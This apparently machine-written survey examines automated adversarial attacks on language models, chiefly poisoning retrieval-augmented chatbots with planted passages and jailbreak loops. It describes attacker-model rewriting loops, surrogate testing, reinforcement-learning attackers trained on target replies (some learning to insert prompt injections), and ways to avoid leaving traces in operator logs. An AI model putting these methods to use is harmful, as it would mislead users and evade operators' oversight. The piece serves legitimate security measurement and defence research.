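# Machine-written adversarial text against language models: rewriting loops, query budgets and the measurement of success

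## Poisoned passages, target models and the limits on an attacker

Adversarial text is text written or altered to make a language model produce a wrong or unwanted output. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models to do much of the writing. One model drafts the text, a second model receives it, and a check on the second model's output determines whether the first should try again. Papers often report success rates above 90%, but the meaning of these rates depends heavily on how many tries the attacker had and what the attacker could see and change during the attack.

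### How a question becomes an answer

Many of the systems under study use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up passages in a document collection and gives them to the model with the user's question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) because language models store facts from their training, but it is hard to trace those facts to a source or add new ones.

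Suppose a city runs a chatbot on its website, and a visitor asks which day the city museum is closed. The developers have split the website into, say, 20,000 passages. A component called the retriever converts the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It scores each passage by its similarity to the question and keeps the k highest-scoring passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets k to 5 by default, a typical choice. The software then puts the five passages and the question into a single prompt, and the language model uses that prompt to write its answer. If one of the five is the museum's page of opening hours, the model will probably answer "Monday".

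The other 19,995 passages never reach the model, so a false passage outside the top five does no harm to this answer. But this basic design selects passages only by similarity, with no check on whether they are true.

### False claims, hidden instructions and refused requests

A poisoned passage is a false or misleading text that someone places in the collection so that the system will fetch it and repeat its claim. Here it might be a page stating that the museum closes on Tuesdays. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for the attack to work. The retriever must rank the passage among the top k, and the model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its prompt. The passage stays in the collection, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that its effect can persist across queries and sessions, so one successful edit can mislead every later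 visitor who asks about the museum.

Prompt injection differs from passage poisoning, though the two are often called by the same name. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text contains an instruction, and the attack works if the model follows it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. A document with a hidden instruction is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never interacts with the model directly. A poisoned passage doesn't need to contain an instruction. It makes a claim that the model uses as evidence, as the designers of a RAG system intend. A filter that looks for commands will therefore miss a poisoned passage that contains none.

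The literature disagrees on whether poisoning a knowledge base is a form of indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as one, since both require control over a document that the system will later fetch. Zou and colleagues treat the two separately, as do Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*. Separating them is more useful for choosing a defence.

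In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a request to get an output that the developers have trained the model to refuse. When an attacker poisons a passage instead, the user is the victim and has asked an innocent question.

Most published work on query budgets (the largest number of model calls allowed for one attack goal) concerns jailbreaks, but the same counting problems arise when the goal is to make a model give the wrong closing day for a museum. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, observe that most jailbreak studies report a success rate and ignore the number of calls it took. They re-ran 11 attacks under a common limit on calls to the model under attack, and separately counted calls to the model that writes the attacks. Jailbreak success rates should not be applied to the museum case, because a jailbreak has to get past safety training, whereas a false closing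 day gives a model no reason to refuse.

### Attacker model, target model, surrogate model, judge

The target model is the language model, or the system built on it, that the attacker wants to mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats settings such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the sampling temperature as part of the target system, so the same model can give different results under two configurations. In a RAG system, the target also includes the retriever and the document collection.

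The attacker model, which writes the adversarial text and rewrites it after a failure, need not be large. He and colleagues used an open model with 7 billion parameters, partly to avoid a commercial provider's safety filters.

A surrogate model is a stand-in for the target that the attacker controls and can call at will. The attacker tests texts on it, hoping that those that mislead the surrogate will also mislead the target. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack direct if the attacker built it on the target, and a transfer attack if the attacker built it on another model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a partial form of surrogate testing for RAG, which checks only whether a model gives the false answer from the document, without involving the target's retriever.

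The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, formally as a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can be a person, a second language model or a simple rule, and its mistakes distort the reported success rate. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested six automatic judges on 100 pairs of prompt and response that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority in 88% of cases but counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, counted 7% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 47% of the real ones. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount. Another team could defend choosing a judge that misses fewer successes, and would report a higher success rate for the same attack. A study may also use one judge to steer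 the rewriting and another to score the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that what matters is whether the output was in fact a failure of the system, not what either judge decided.

This division of labour grew out of older work on text classifiers and question-answering software. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added automatically generated distracting sentences to paragraphs, the closest precursor of the poisoned passage. The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36% on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. A year later Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, swapped words in film reviews for near-synonyms until a sentiment classifier changed its verdict. Their program used only the classifier's outputs and confidence scores, stopped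 at the first success or after 20 rounds, and succeeded on 97% of the reviews. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, noted that new attacks often came with a looser set of permitted changes, which made it impossible to tell whether a higher success rate came from a better search. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write the test cases. It put half a million questions to a chatbot, and a trained classifier counted 18,444 of the replies as offensive. In that simplest version the model writing the questions learned nothing from the replies. Chao and colleagues added feedback by giving the attacker model each failed prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score. Companies now run such tests on their own products, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt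 injection attacks* (2025) describes for a browser agent.

### What the attacker can know, query and write

Every experiment assumes that its attacker can do some things and not others. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. Three published examples show how much threat models can vary.

| Study | What the attacker knows | Calls to the target model while writing | What the attacker can write |
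|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | The questions; in one setting also the retriever's parameters | None | Five passages per question |
| *ToxicRAG* | The questions, but nothing about the retriever or the model | None | One document per question |
| Chao and colleagues (jailbreaks) | Nothing about the model's internals | Up to 90 per goal | The request itself |

All three studies describe a "black-box" attack, but they don't all use the term in the same way. In the NIST scheme set out by Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it, while a white-box attacker knows everything about it. Chao and colleagues use "black-box" in roughly this sense. The black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the language model or the retriever. Their white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters but no access to the language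 model, which the NIST scheme would class as grey-box. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) follows Zou and colleagues' usage and tests its defence against the white-box attacker because that attacker is stronger. The attacker in *RAGSentinel* (2026) is somewhere in between. It knows the question, the family of retriever and the subject area, and is aware that some defence may be in place.

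All of these poisoning studies assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, which probably deserves more attention than the assumption about the retriever. Visitors to the city's website may ask when the museum is shut or whether it opens on Tuesdays, and a passage that ranks first for one wording may rank lower for another. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* treats attacks on known questions separately from attacks that target a whole range of questions nobody has asked yet. Assuming a known question is harmless when testing a defence, since a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand an ignorant one, but it inflates estimates of how dangerous an attack is.

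Querying the target gives an attacker feedback but risks detection. He and colleagues note that commercial providers impose quotas and rate limits, and that repeated adversarial queries can trigger abuse detection or account suspension. An attacker who needs 90 calls to reach a goal leaves 90 entries in the operator's logs, while one who tests on a surrogate leaves none but can't know whether the text will work on the real system. If two studies both report 80% success, one with calls to the target and one without, the second should worry an operator more, because monitoring queries would not have caught the preparation.

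Success rates are easiest to misread when the attacker can add many passages. In the default experiment of Zou and colleagues, the retriever returns five passages and the attacker contributes five. On Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, but for most of them its prompt contained hardly any true information that could counter the false claim. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that attacks of this type are effective only when the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, which seems right for the default experiment. *RAGSentinel*, a defence, assumes that poisoned documents make up less than half of the retrieved set, or at most two of five passages, so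 it does not cover the default attack of Zou and colleagues. *ToxicRAG* uses a single poisoned document, which leaves room for up to four honest passages, so its successes are better evidence of how readily the model favours a false source over true ones.

Whether an attacker could add even one passage depends on the collection. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and they mention that insiders could get into a company's private files. *ToxicRAG* evaluates only what happens once the attacker has access. For the museum, the answer depends on whether the city's collection includes pages that the public can edit.

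### The attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge marks as reached. For poisoned passages, a goal is a target question together with the false answer the attacker wants. With M questions Q₁ to Q_M and false answers R₁ to R_M,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} J(\text{answer to } Q_i,\; R_i),$$

where J is the judge's 1 or 0.

An attacker might target ten questions about the city, such as the museum's closing day, the price of a bus ticket and the year the bridge opened. The attacker picks a false answer for each and plants the passages. When an evaluator asks the chatbot the ten questions, seven of the replies contain the attacker's answer, so the ASR is 7/10, or 70%. The other three replies count as failures, though one might be correct, another a refusal and the third wrong in a way the attacker didn't intend. An ASR of 70% therefore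 does not mean that the system was right 30% of the time. The formula also doesn't subtract errors that the chatbot would have made anyway. Without any attack, Zou and colleagues' default system answered only 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions correctly.

Ten questions are also very few. If they are a random sample of the questions people might ask, the 95% confidence interval for seven successes out of ten is roughly 35% to 93%. Zou and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset.

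They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the false answer as a string. This check takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it would also count a reply such as "Monday, although one page says Tuesday" as a success. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the ASR against GPT-4 on Natural Questions was 92%, compared with 97% under the string check. For PaLM 2, an older Google model, the figures were 98% and 97%. The check is good enough to show that the attack works, but too coarse to rank two attacks whose success rates differ by a few points.

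The formula also leaves out how many times the attacker tried. If each question got a single attempt, 70% is the one-shot success rate. If each got up to B attempts and one success was enough, 70% is instead ASR@B, and the seven successes may have taken seven attempts or many more. Chouldechova and colleagues liken confusing such figures to comparing one group's two-year survival with another's three-year survival in a clinical trial.

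## How a passage is generated, tested and rewritten

Zou and colleagues tested every poisoned passage before adding it to the collection. GPT-4 wrote a draft and then answered the target question with that draft as its only source. If it didn't give the intended false answer, it wrote another draft, up to a limit of 50. Three later attacks differ from this loop mainly in what the attacker learns from a failed draft.

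### Two conditions for one passage

The attacker wants the highest possible ASR but can't see the collection or query the target model, so there is no way to search for the best passages directly. Zou and colleagues replace the search with their conditions on retrieval and generation, which each passage should meet. For a question Q, a false answer R, a passage P and a collection D, they are

$$P \in E_k(Q;\, D \cup \{P\}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{LLM}(Q;\, \{P\}) = R.$$

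Here E_k is the set of k passages that the retriever returns, and LLM(Q; {P}) is the model's answer to Q when it has read only P. The left-hand formula is the retrieval condition, and the right-hand one is the generation condition. In the museum example, the generation condition requires a model that reads only the planted page to answer "Tuesday".

The generation condition tests whether P misleads the model on its own, but in the target system the model reads P with four other passages, which may agree or disagree with it. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that misleads a model on its own is also more likely to do so alongside others. That is plausible, but they call both conditions necessary, and the generation condition isn't strictly so. A passage that fails on its own can still contribute if the four others make the same claim. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee success,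 since the model may follow accurate passages instead.

The conditions can also conflict, since a text may be very similar to the question and yet claim nothing. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts, one for each condition. In their comparison attacks on Natural Questions, two kinds of passage made only for retrieval filled 99% or more of the retrieved places, but the model gave the false answer to no more than 3% of the questions. Passages with only the false claim filled 48% of the places and had an attack success rate of 69%. Passages with both parts filled 96% of the places and had a success rate of 97%.

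The claim alone filled 99% of the retrieved places and had an attack success rate of 100% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Perhaps those questions name so many people and works that any passage on the subject resembles them. The retrieval condition is barely an obstacle on question sets like this one, though it is harder to meet on others.

When the attacker knew the retriever's parameters, the attacker's share of retrieved passages rose from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS-MARCO, a set of search-engine queries. But the ASR against PaLM 2 stayed the same on Natural Questions and fell by one percentage point on MS-MARCO.

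### From draft to accepted passage

The loop tests only the generation condition. For each passage it runs as follows.

1. GPT-4 receives the question and the false answer, and writes a draft of about 30 words.
2. GPT-4 receives the question again, this time with the draft as its only source, and answers it.
3. If the answer is the false one, the attacker accepts the draft. Otherwise the attacker discards it and goes back to step 1 with the same instructions.
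4. If 50 trials have failed, the attacker keeps the last draft anyway.

The attacker then adds text meant to get the passage retrieved, and plants the passage. The attacker runs the loop five times independently for each question.

GPT-4 is both the attacker model and the surrogate model here, and the loop never calls the target. GPT-4 was also one of the eight target models. In that case the attacker tested drafts on the same model it was attacking, though without the retriever or the competing passages. This gave no visible advantage, since the ASR against GPT-4 was 97%, 93% and 92% on the three datasets, about the same as against PaLM 2.

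After a failed trial, the attacker model receives neither the rejected draft nor the answer that the draft produced. The next draft differs only because GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 1, at which the same instructions yield different texts. The procedure is therefore repeated sampling with a filter, and can only loosely be called rewriting.

Zou and colleagues keep the fiftieth draft even if it fails the test like the 49 before it, so a planted passage is not always one that passed. This is a sensible choice for measurement, because every question gets its five passages and the ASR covers all 100 questions in a dataset. If they had dropped the questions for which GPT-4 couldn't write a convincing passage, the ASR would probably have been higher but less informative.

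### Results of the reference loop

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of the three datasets, in ten rounds of ten with no repeats. All the questions had short factual answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a false answer to each and checked by hand that it differed from the true one. The attacker planted five passages per question, or 1,500 in all. The figures below are for the black-box setting.

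| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the collection | 2,681,468 | 5,233,329 | 8,841,823 |
| Correct answers without an attack (PaLM 2) | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Attacker's share of the retrieved passages | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| ASR with PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Range of ASR over eight models | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
| Average GPT-4 queries per passage | 1.62 | 1.24 | 2.69 |

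The size of the collection offered little protection, because a passage competes only with texts that resemble the question.

The last row probably counts drafts rather than calls to GPT-4. Even a draft that passes at once takes two calls, one to write it and one to test it, but two of the averages are below two. If so, the true number of calls is about twice as high.

An average also reveals little about the hard cases. The 2.69 for MS-MARCO could mean that most passages took two or three drafts, or that 28 passages in every 29 passed at once and the remaining one used all 50 trials. The difference matters to an evaluator because, in the second case, a few questions resist the attack almost completely while the rest offer no resistance.

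Zou and colleagues also varied the limit on trials. On Natural Questions, the ASR was already high with a limit of one, rose a little as the limit increased, and levelled off at about ten, so the other 40 permitted trials made no measurable difference. With a limit of one, the attacker keeps the only draft even if it fails the test. Most of the 97% therefore came from GPT-4's first drafts, and from having five of them in a prompt with room for five passages.

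The attack also worked without GPT-4 as the attacker model. When Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters wrote the passages, given two examples, the attack success rate (ASR) against PaLM 2 was 92% on Natural Questions and 79% on MS-MARCO.

The eight target models all date from 2023 or earlier: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna, an open model derived from Llama. The results are still useful for comparing rewriting loops, but they are a poor estimate of how often a current system would repeat a planted claim.

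### Four kinds of feedback

When a draft fails, the attacker can write a fresh one, as in the reference loop, or try to learn from the failure. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker model revises the failed draft. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) adds written criticism, in which a model explains why one draft scored better than another. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker model itself on its successes and failures.

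| Loop | What the attacker queries to test a draft | What comes back | When the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draft (Zou and colleagues) | A surrogate language model | Whether the answer was the false one | First success, or 50 trials; the last draft stays |
| Revision (*ToxicRAG*) | A surrogate language model | Whether the answer contained the false one | First success, or two revisions; the latest draft stays |
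| Written criticism (Chen and colleagues) | A surrogate retriever, a surrogate language model and a judge | Two scores and the judge's reasons | Three rounds without improvement, or 20 rounds; the best-scoring draft stays |
| Training (Xi and colleagues) | The target system | Whether the answer was the false one | When training converges; the product is a trained attacker model |

The upper three loops run entirely on models that the attacker controls, so their test results are only predictions about the target. In the training loop, each test is a real attack on the target system.

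### Revising on a surrogate

In *ToxicRAG* the attacker can plant only one document per question, so no other planted document can make up for a weak draft. Testing probably matters more here than when the attacker can plant five.

The loop starts with a complete draft. A surrogate model reads the draft and answers the question, and the software checks whether the surrogate's response contains the false answer, ignoring case. If it doesn't, the attacker model gets the draft back and strengthens it. By default, this can happen twice, so each document has at most three versions.

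Revision changed the attack success rate little. The researchers varied the maximum number of revisions from zero to four, and the unrevised documents already accounted for much of the success. However, the researchers ran each setting only once, and the software didn't record how many drafts went back for revision. If nearly all drafts passed the first check, the loop rarely ran, and the experiment can't show whether revision works.

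The check is easy to pass because the surrogate's input contains no genuine passage that contradicts the draft, and a reply that mentions both the true and the false answer counts as a success. The same DeepSeek model writes the drafts, acts as the surrogate and judges the final answers, so a weakness in that model could affect all three stages.

The loop also doesn't test the retrieval condition. On MS-MARCO, the standard retriever returned no poisoned document in its top five results for 34% of the questions. The loop could not have detected this, however many revisions it made, because the surrogate always receives the draft directly.

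### Scores and written criticism

Chen and colleagues give their attacker a harder task. The attacker doesn't know the users' questions and can plant only one document, which has to compete with long texts such as biomedical abstracts and financial reports. The attacker therefore generates a set of likely questions and tests drafts against those.

Each draft gets two scores, one for retrieval and one for misleading effect, which count equally toward its total. A surrogate retriever measures how similar the draft is to a sample of the generated questions. A surrogate language model then answers a question using the draft and the genuine document on which the attacker based it. It answers once with the documents in each order, because models can favour whichever comes first. A judge decides, with reasons, whether each answer follows the false claim.

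This test is stricter than the one in the reference loop because the draft has to succeed against the truth, not only on its own. It also checks both conditions that Zou and colleagues set out.

The attacker model then compares the best draft so far with the worst, writes a diagnosis of the difference, turns it into a list of edits and produces six new versions of the best draft. The software scores all six and the next round begins. A run that uses all 20 rounds produces 120 new drafts. Each draft needs at least two surrogate answers and two verdicts, so a full run takes at least 480 test calls for a single document. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a fairly large amount of computation.

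Such a run continues after a success because its purpose is to find the highest score. Each score is based on a small random sample of questions and two answers, so the best of 120 scores is partly luck. This luck doesn't inflate the published success rates, because Chen and colleagues measured them with real questions kept out of the loop, a different judge and a different target system, which combined GPT-4o mini with another retriever.

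The attack on a single fact had a reported success rate of 78% on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, 96% on the financial reports of FinQA and 75% on TiEBe, a dataset of news events. These rates cover only the trials in which the retriever returned the poisoned document. On BioASQ it did so in 757 of 1,000 trials, and the model followed the false claim in 593 of those. The definition of ASR used so far counts every trial, which gives a rate of 59% on BioASQ. The other two rates hardly change, because the retriever almost always returned the document on those datasets.

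On the same count, documents that hadn't been through the loop succeeded in 34% of the BioASQ trials. The rise from 34% to 59% is much larger than the gains Zou and colleagues got from extra trials or *ToxicRAG* got from extra revisions, although part of it came from a better set of generated questions. The rise is probably larger because first drafts fail more often in this setting. A loop can only help with goals that the first draft misses, and first drafts missed few goals against the older systems.

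### Training on the target system

The loop of Xi and colleagues uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. A small attacker model writes passages for a batch of questions. The attacker plants them in the target's collection, puts the questions to the target system and compares each answer with the false one. The reward for a passage is

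$$R = \lambda\, r_{\text{success}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{similarity}},$$

where r_success is 1 if the system gave the false answer and 0 if it didn't, r_similarity mainly measures how many words the passage shares with the question, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker can calculate the similarity without the target. It is there because almost every passage fails early in training, and a long run of zeros gives the model no direction in which to improve.

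Training adjusts the attacker model's parameters after each batch so, unlike in the other three loops, what the model learns from one question carries over to the next. Xi and colleagues expect the trained model to write passages for new questions too, but warn that it may do badly on question types missing from its training.

The experiments compared the trained attacker model with the method of Zou and colleagues and with a simple form of revision, in which the attacker model sees a yes-or-no result for each earlier attempt on the target and tries again. The target systems retrieved ten passages, of which the attacker had planted one or three. Over 27 combinations of dataset, target model and system design, the average attack success rate was 46% for the method of Zou and colleagues, 56% for revision and 81% for the trained attacker model.

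So a yes or no from the real system added about ten points when the attacker model only read it, and considerably more when the attacker was trained on it. The 46% is also far below the rates Zou and colleagues reported. The target models here were newer and the attacker controlled a much smaller share of the prompt, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Almost all of the gain from training depended on access to the target in one configuration tested by Xi and colleagues, with Qwen3-8B as the target model and three planted passages. When they removed the success signal and trained on similarity alone, the ASR fell from 72% to 48% on Natural Questions, from 82% to 76% on HotpotQA and from 78% to 20% on MS-MARCO. The untrained method of Zou and colleagues scored 52%, 75% and 48% in the same configuration, so training without the target's answers was about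 as good as no training on the first two datasets and much worse on MS-MARCO. Removing the similarity score instead lowered the ASR to 24% or less on every dataset, so the target's yes or no was not enough to train on by itself.

Training with the combined reward also led the attacker model to write some passages that included instructions on how the target model should answer, rather than only a false fact, which makes them prompt injections. The attacker had not been told to do this, but the success part of the reward depended only on whether the target gave the false answer, and instructions were one way to get it. Many of the published examples are so repetitive or self-contradictory that a person reading the collection would notice them at once, and a filter that looks for commands could catch some.

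This kind of training is cheap. Xi and colleagues needed about one hour on a graphics processor, and about $0.70 in fees when the target was a commercial DeepSeek model. Access to the target system is a bigger obstacle. *RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that training typically takes hundreds to thousands of cycles and acknowledges that system monitors might notice. Each cycle writes a passage to the collection and puts a question to the system. An attack listed in these experiments as using one passage per question may therefore have planted hundreds of passages before the evaluation began.

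## What counts toward the budget

The training run of Xi and colleagues took little computing time and cost little in fees, but it probably put hundreds of false passages into the target's collection. A city running that target could find the passages but would never learn the computing time or the fees. The same attack can therefore look small or large, depending on which of these figures is reported.

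### What the operator can see

| Resource | What it counts | What the target's operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Replies that the target model generates for the attacker | All of them, in the system's logs |
| Attacker calls | Drafts and rewrites by the attacker model | Nothing |
| Surrogate calls | Test answers from a stand-in model | Nothing |
| Judge calls | Verdicts on attempts | Nothing |
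| Writes | Passages placed in the document collection | All of them, if the collection keeps an edit history |
| Tokens | Word fragments that the models read and generate | Only those in target calls |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations that the models perform | Only the target model's share |

An operator may see a call without recognising it as part of an attack. The risk of a suspended account is one reason He and colleagues make target calls their main budget. That reason is weaker for poisoned passages, because someone who asks a city chatbot four times when the museum closes looks like any other visitor, and the planted page is more suspicious than the questions.

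Researchers also need a rule for what counts as one call. He et al. count every reply that the target generates, including refusals, blocked replies and warm-up rounds, so ten replies to one batched request count as ten calls. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a reporting check for papers that describe a run with five rounds on the target as "one query".

*Learning to Coordinate* (2026) sensibly counts a judge call toward the budget if the verdict informs the attacker's next decision, but not if the researchers are only re-scoring saved replies at the end. It also counts failed calls, and it counts a conversation's history again each time a model rereads it.

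Some published runtimes leave out nearly all the time an attack takes. Zou and colleagues give the black-box runtime for a Natural Questions passage as 1.45 microseconds, which covers only preparing the finished text for retrieval, not the time GPT-4 spent writing it.

### Equal limits on target calls

He and colleagues gave each attack up to 100 target calls per harmful request and stopped at the first success. They counted each target call as one attempt and could then report ASR@B for any B up to 100. Llama Guard 4 was the judge.

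The ranking of two attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, depended on the budget B. In TAP, an attacker model branches out from earlier requests and drops the weak branches. Best-of-N uses no attacker model and sends randomly altered copies of the request until one works. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 calls but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100.

TAP's lead at 5 calls is better evidence than Best-of-N's lead at 100. Of the 200 requests in the test, TAP succeeded on 34 more than Best-of-N at 5 calls and nine fewer at 100. Best-of-N also used more of its allowance, averaging 27.4 calls per request to TAP's 16.2.

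The same crossing appears in the average over five target models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. In this table, PAIR is the method of Chao and colleagues, and ReNeLLM is another attack that uses an attacker model.

| ASR within | 1 target call | 5 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
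| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Of the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked this way, PAIR came last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. PAIR learns from the target's replies and has few to learn from at first, while each random copy adds another chance of success until the budget runs out.

The crossing doesn't happen on every model. On GPT-4o, with the 200-request set, TAP still led by 85.0% to 54.5% at 100 calls. A full curve for each model is therefore much more useful than a general claim that one method overtakes another.

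### Many attacker calls behind one target call

ReNeLLM leads at every limit in the table, but it does much of its rewriting and checking before it calls the target. The attacker model rewrites the request, and a filter model checks whether the new version is still harmful. If it isn't, the attacker model tries again, up to ten times. The target's logs contain only the version it is sent.

For each method, He and colleagues found the smallest limit on target calls that reached a given success rate, and the average number of attacker calls at that limit. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench.

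| | Limit on target calls for 60% success | Average attacker calls at that limit | Limit for 90% success | Average attacker calls at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.46 | 4 | 30.34 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.59 | 89 | 58.53 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.14 | Not reached | – |

ReNeLLM looks 13 times as efficient as PAIR at 60% success when measured by target calls, but less than half as efficient when measured by attacker calls. The first figure exaggerates ReNeLLM's advantage because it uses PAIR's limit of 13 target calls, and PAIR's runs often stopped early. Those runs averaged 7.14 attacker calls, and PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call, so an average run probably used about seven target calls.

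ReNeLLM uses more than 17.46 calls, since that figure excludes calls to the filter model. Attacker calls also vary in effectiveness. When He and colleagues replaced one 7-billion-parameter attacker model with another of the same size, the average success rate of the AutoDAN attack rose from 27.7% to 49.0%.

None of the counts includes human labour. One set of eight hand-written templates averaged 90.7% across the five target models, with at most eight target calls per request and no attacker calls. He and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't capture token use, prices or the work of writing those templates.

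Their protocol also assumes that every black-box attack must query the target. This is true of jailbreaks but not of poisoned passages. Neither the loop of Zou and colleagues nor the one in *ToxicRAG* calls the target, so a budget that counts only target calls would record zero for both.

### The case for counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a model performs. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where the strength of a system is the amount of work needed to break it. A model with N parameters that processes L tokens performs about 2NL operations. One step of an attack therefore costs roughly

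$$c = 2N_{T}L_{T} + 2N_{J}L_{J} + 2N_{A}L_{A},$$

where the subscripts stand for the target model, the judge and the attacker model. The last term is zero for an attack without an attacker model. Attacks that search with the target's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, need a further term. The gradient attack in this study evaluates 128 candidate texts on the target at every step, yet the query budget counts the step as one.

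Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks with a budget of ten queries. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

| Attack | ASR within ten queries | Average computation to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 94% | 22.8 TFLOPs |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 TFLOPs |
| Gradient search | 73% | 399.7 TFLOPs |

PAIR has a slightly higher success rate than the templates, but the templates need about 40% less computation to reach a 50% success rate. Gradient search needs more than 17 times as much computation as the templates. A limit of ten queries does not measure this difference.

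Ehghaghi and colleagues object to the usual practice for two reasons. First, a success rate at ten queries does not distinguish a model that complies on the first query from one that complies on the tenth. This is a fair criticism of a single figure, but the curves of He and colleagues already separate the two models. Second, queries differ enormously in the resources they use, and this objection applies to the curves as well.

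He and colleagues reply that nobody outside the company can calculate the FLOPs of a closed commercial model. They add that computation and queries aren't interchangeable, since two attacks that use the same amount of computation can make very different numbers of logged calls, which expose the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues concede that FLOPs don't capture practical constraints such as memory and delay.

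The judge is also a problem because its computation counts toward the total but not toward the query budget, and it can dominate the total. On the smallest target, with half a billion parameters, the templates needed 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% success. Ten replies from that target take about 3 TFLOPs at most, so more than half of the total must come from the judge. An attacker whose judge used less computation would need far less in total, and a simple text match would be enough to check for a false closing day.

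The published amounts are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 29 TFLOPs to read 1,800 tokens, the low end of the stated range, and give one verdict, which is more than the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for the whole attack. Either the lengths or the totals are probably wrong, so the ranking of the three attacks is more trustworthy than the amounts.

Whether a budget should count computation or calls to the target depends mainly on where the target runs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked only open models, which an attacker can download and run privately. No provider can then log the calls or close the attacker's account, so computation is the main limit. With a commercial service, the provider does the target's computation and can cut off access, so calls to the target matter more.

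### Two attackers and one chatbot

Suppose two attackers, Ann and Ben, each want the city's chatbot to give false answers to 100 questions, and each succeeds on 70. Ann tests her drafts on a surrogate. She uses an average of 20 drafts, 20 test answers and 20 verdicts per question, and then plants one passage. Ben plants every draft straight away, asks the chatbot the question and has a judge check the reply. If the draft fails, he replaces it, and he needs four rounds on average.

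The attackers' models have 7 billion parameters and process 500 tokens per call, so each call takes 7 TFLOPs. The chatbot has 70 billion parameters and processes 2,000 tokens per call, because its prompt includes the retrieved passages. Each of its replies takes 280 TFLOPs.

| Average per question | Ann | Ben | Who looks more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls | 0 | 4 | Ann |
| Passages written | 1 | 4 | Ann |
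| Calls to all models | 60 | 12 | Ben |
| Computation by all models | 420 TFLOPs | 1,176 TFLOPs | Ann |
| Computation on the attacker's own models | 420 TFLOPs | 56 TFLOPs | Ben |

Ann makes five times as many calls as Ben, but they take about a third of the computation because her models are small. The city's chatbot performs 1,120 of the 1,176 TFLOPs in Ben's attack, so Ben needs little computation of his own. Ann also leaves less for the city to find, with one edit per question compared with Ben's four.

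### Tokens, fees and preparation

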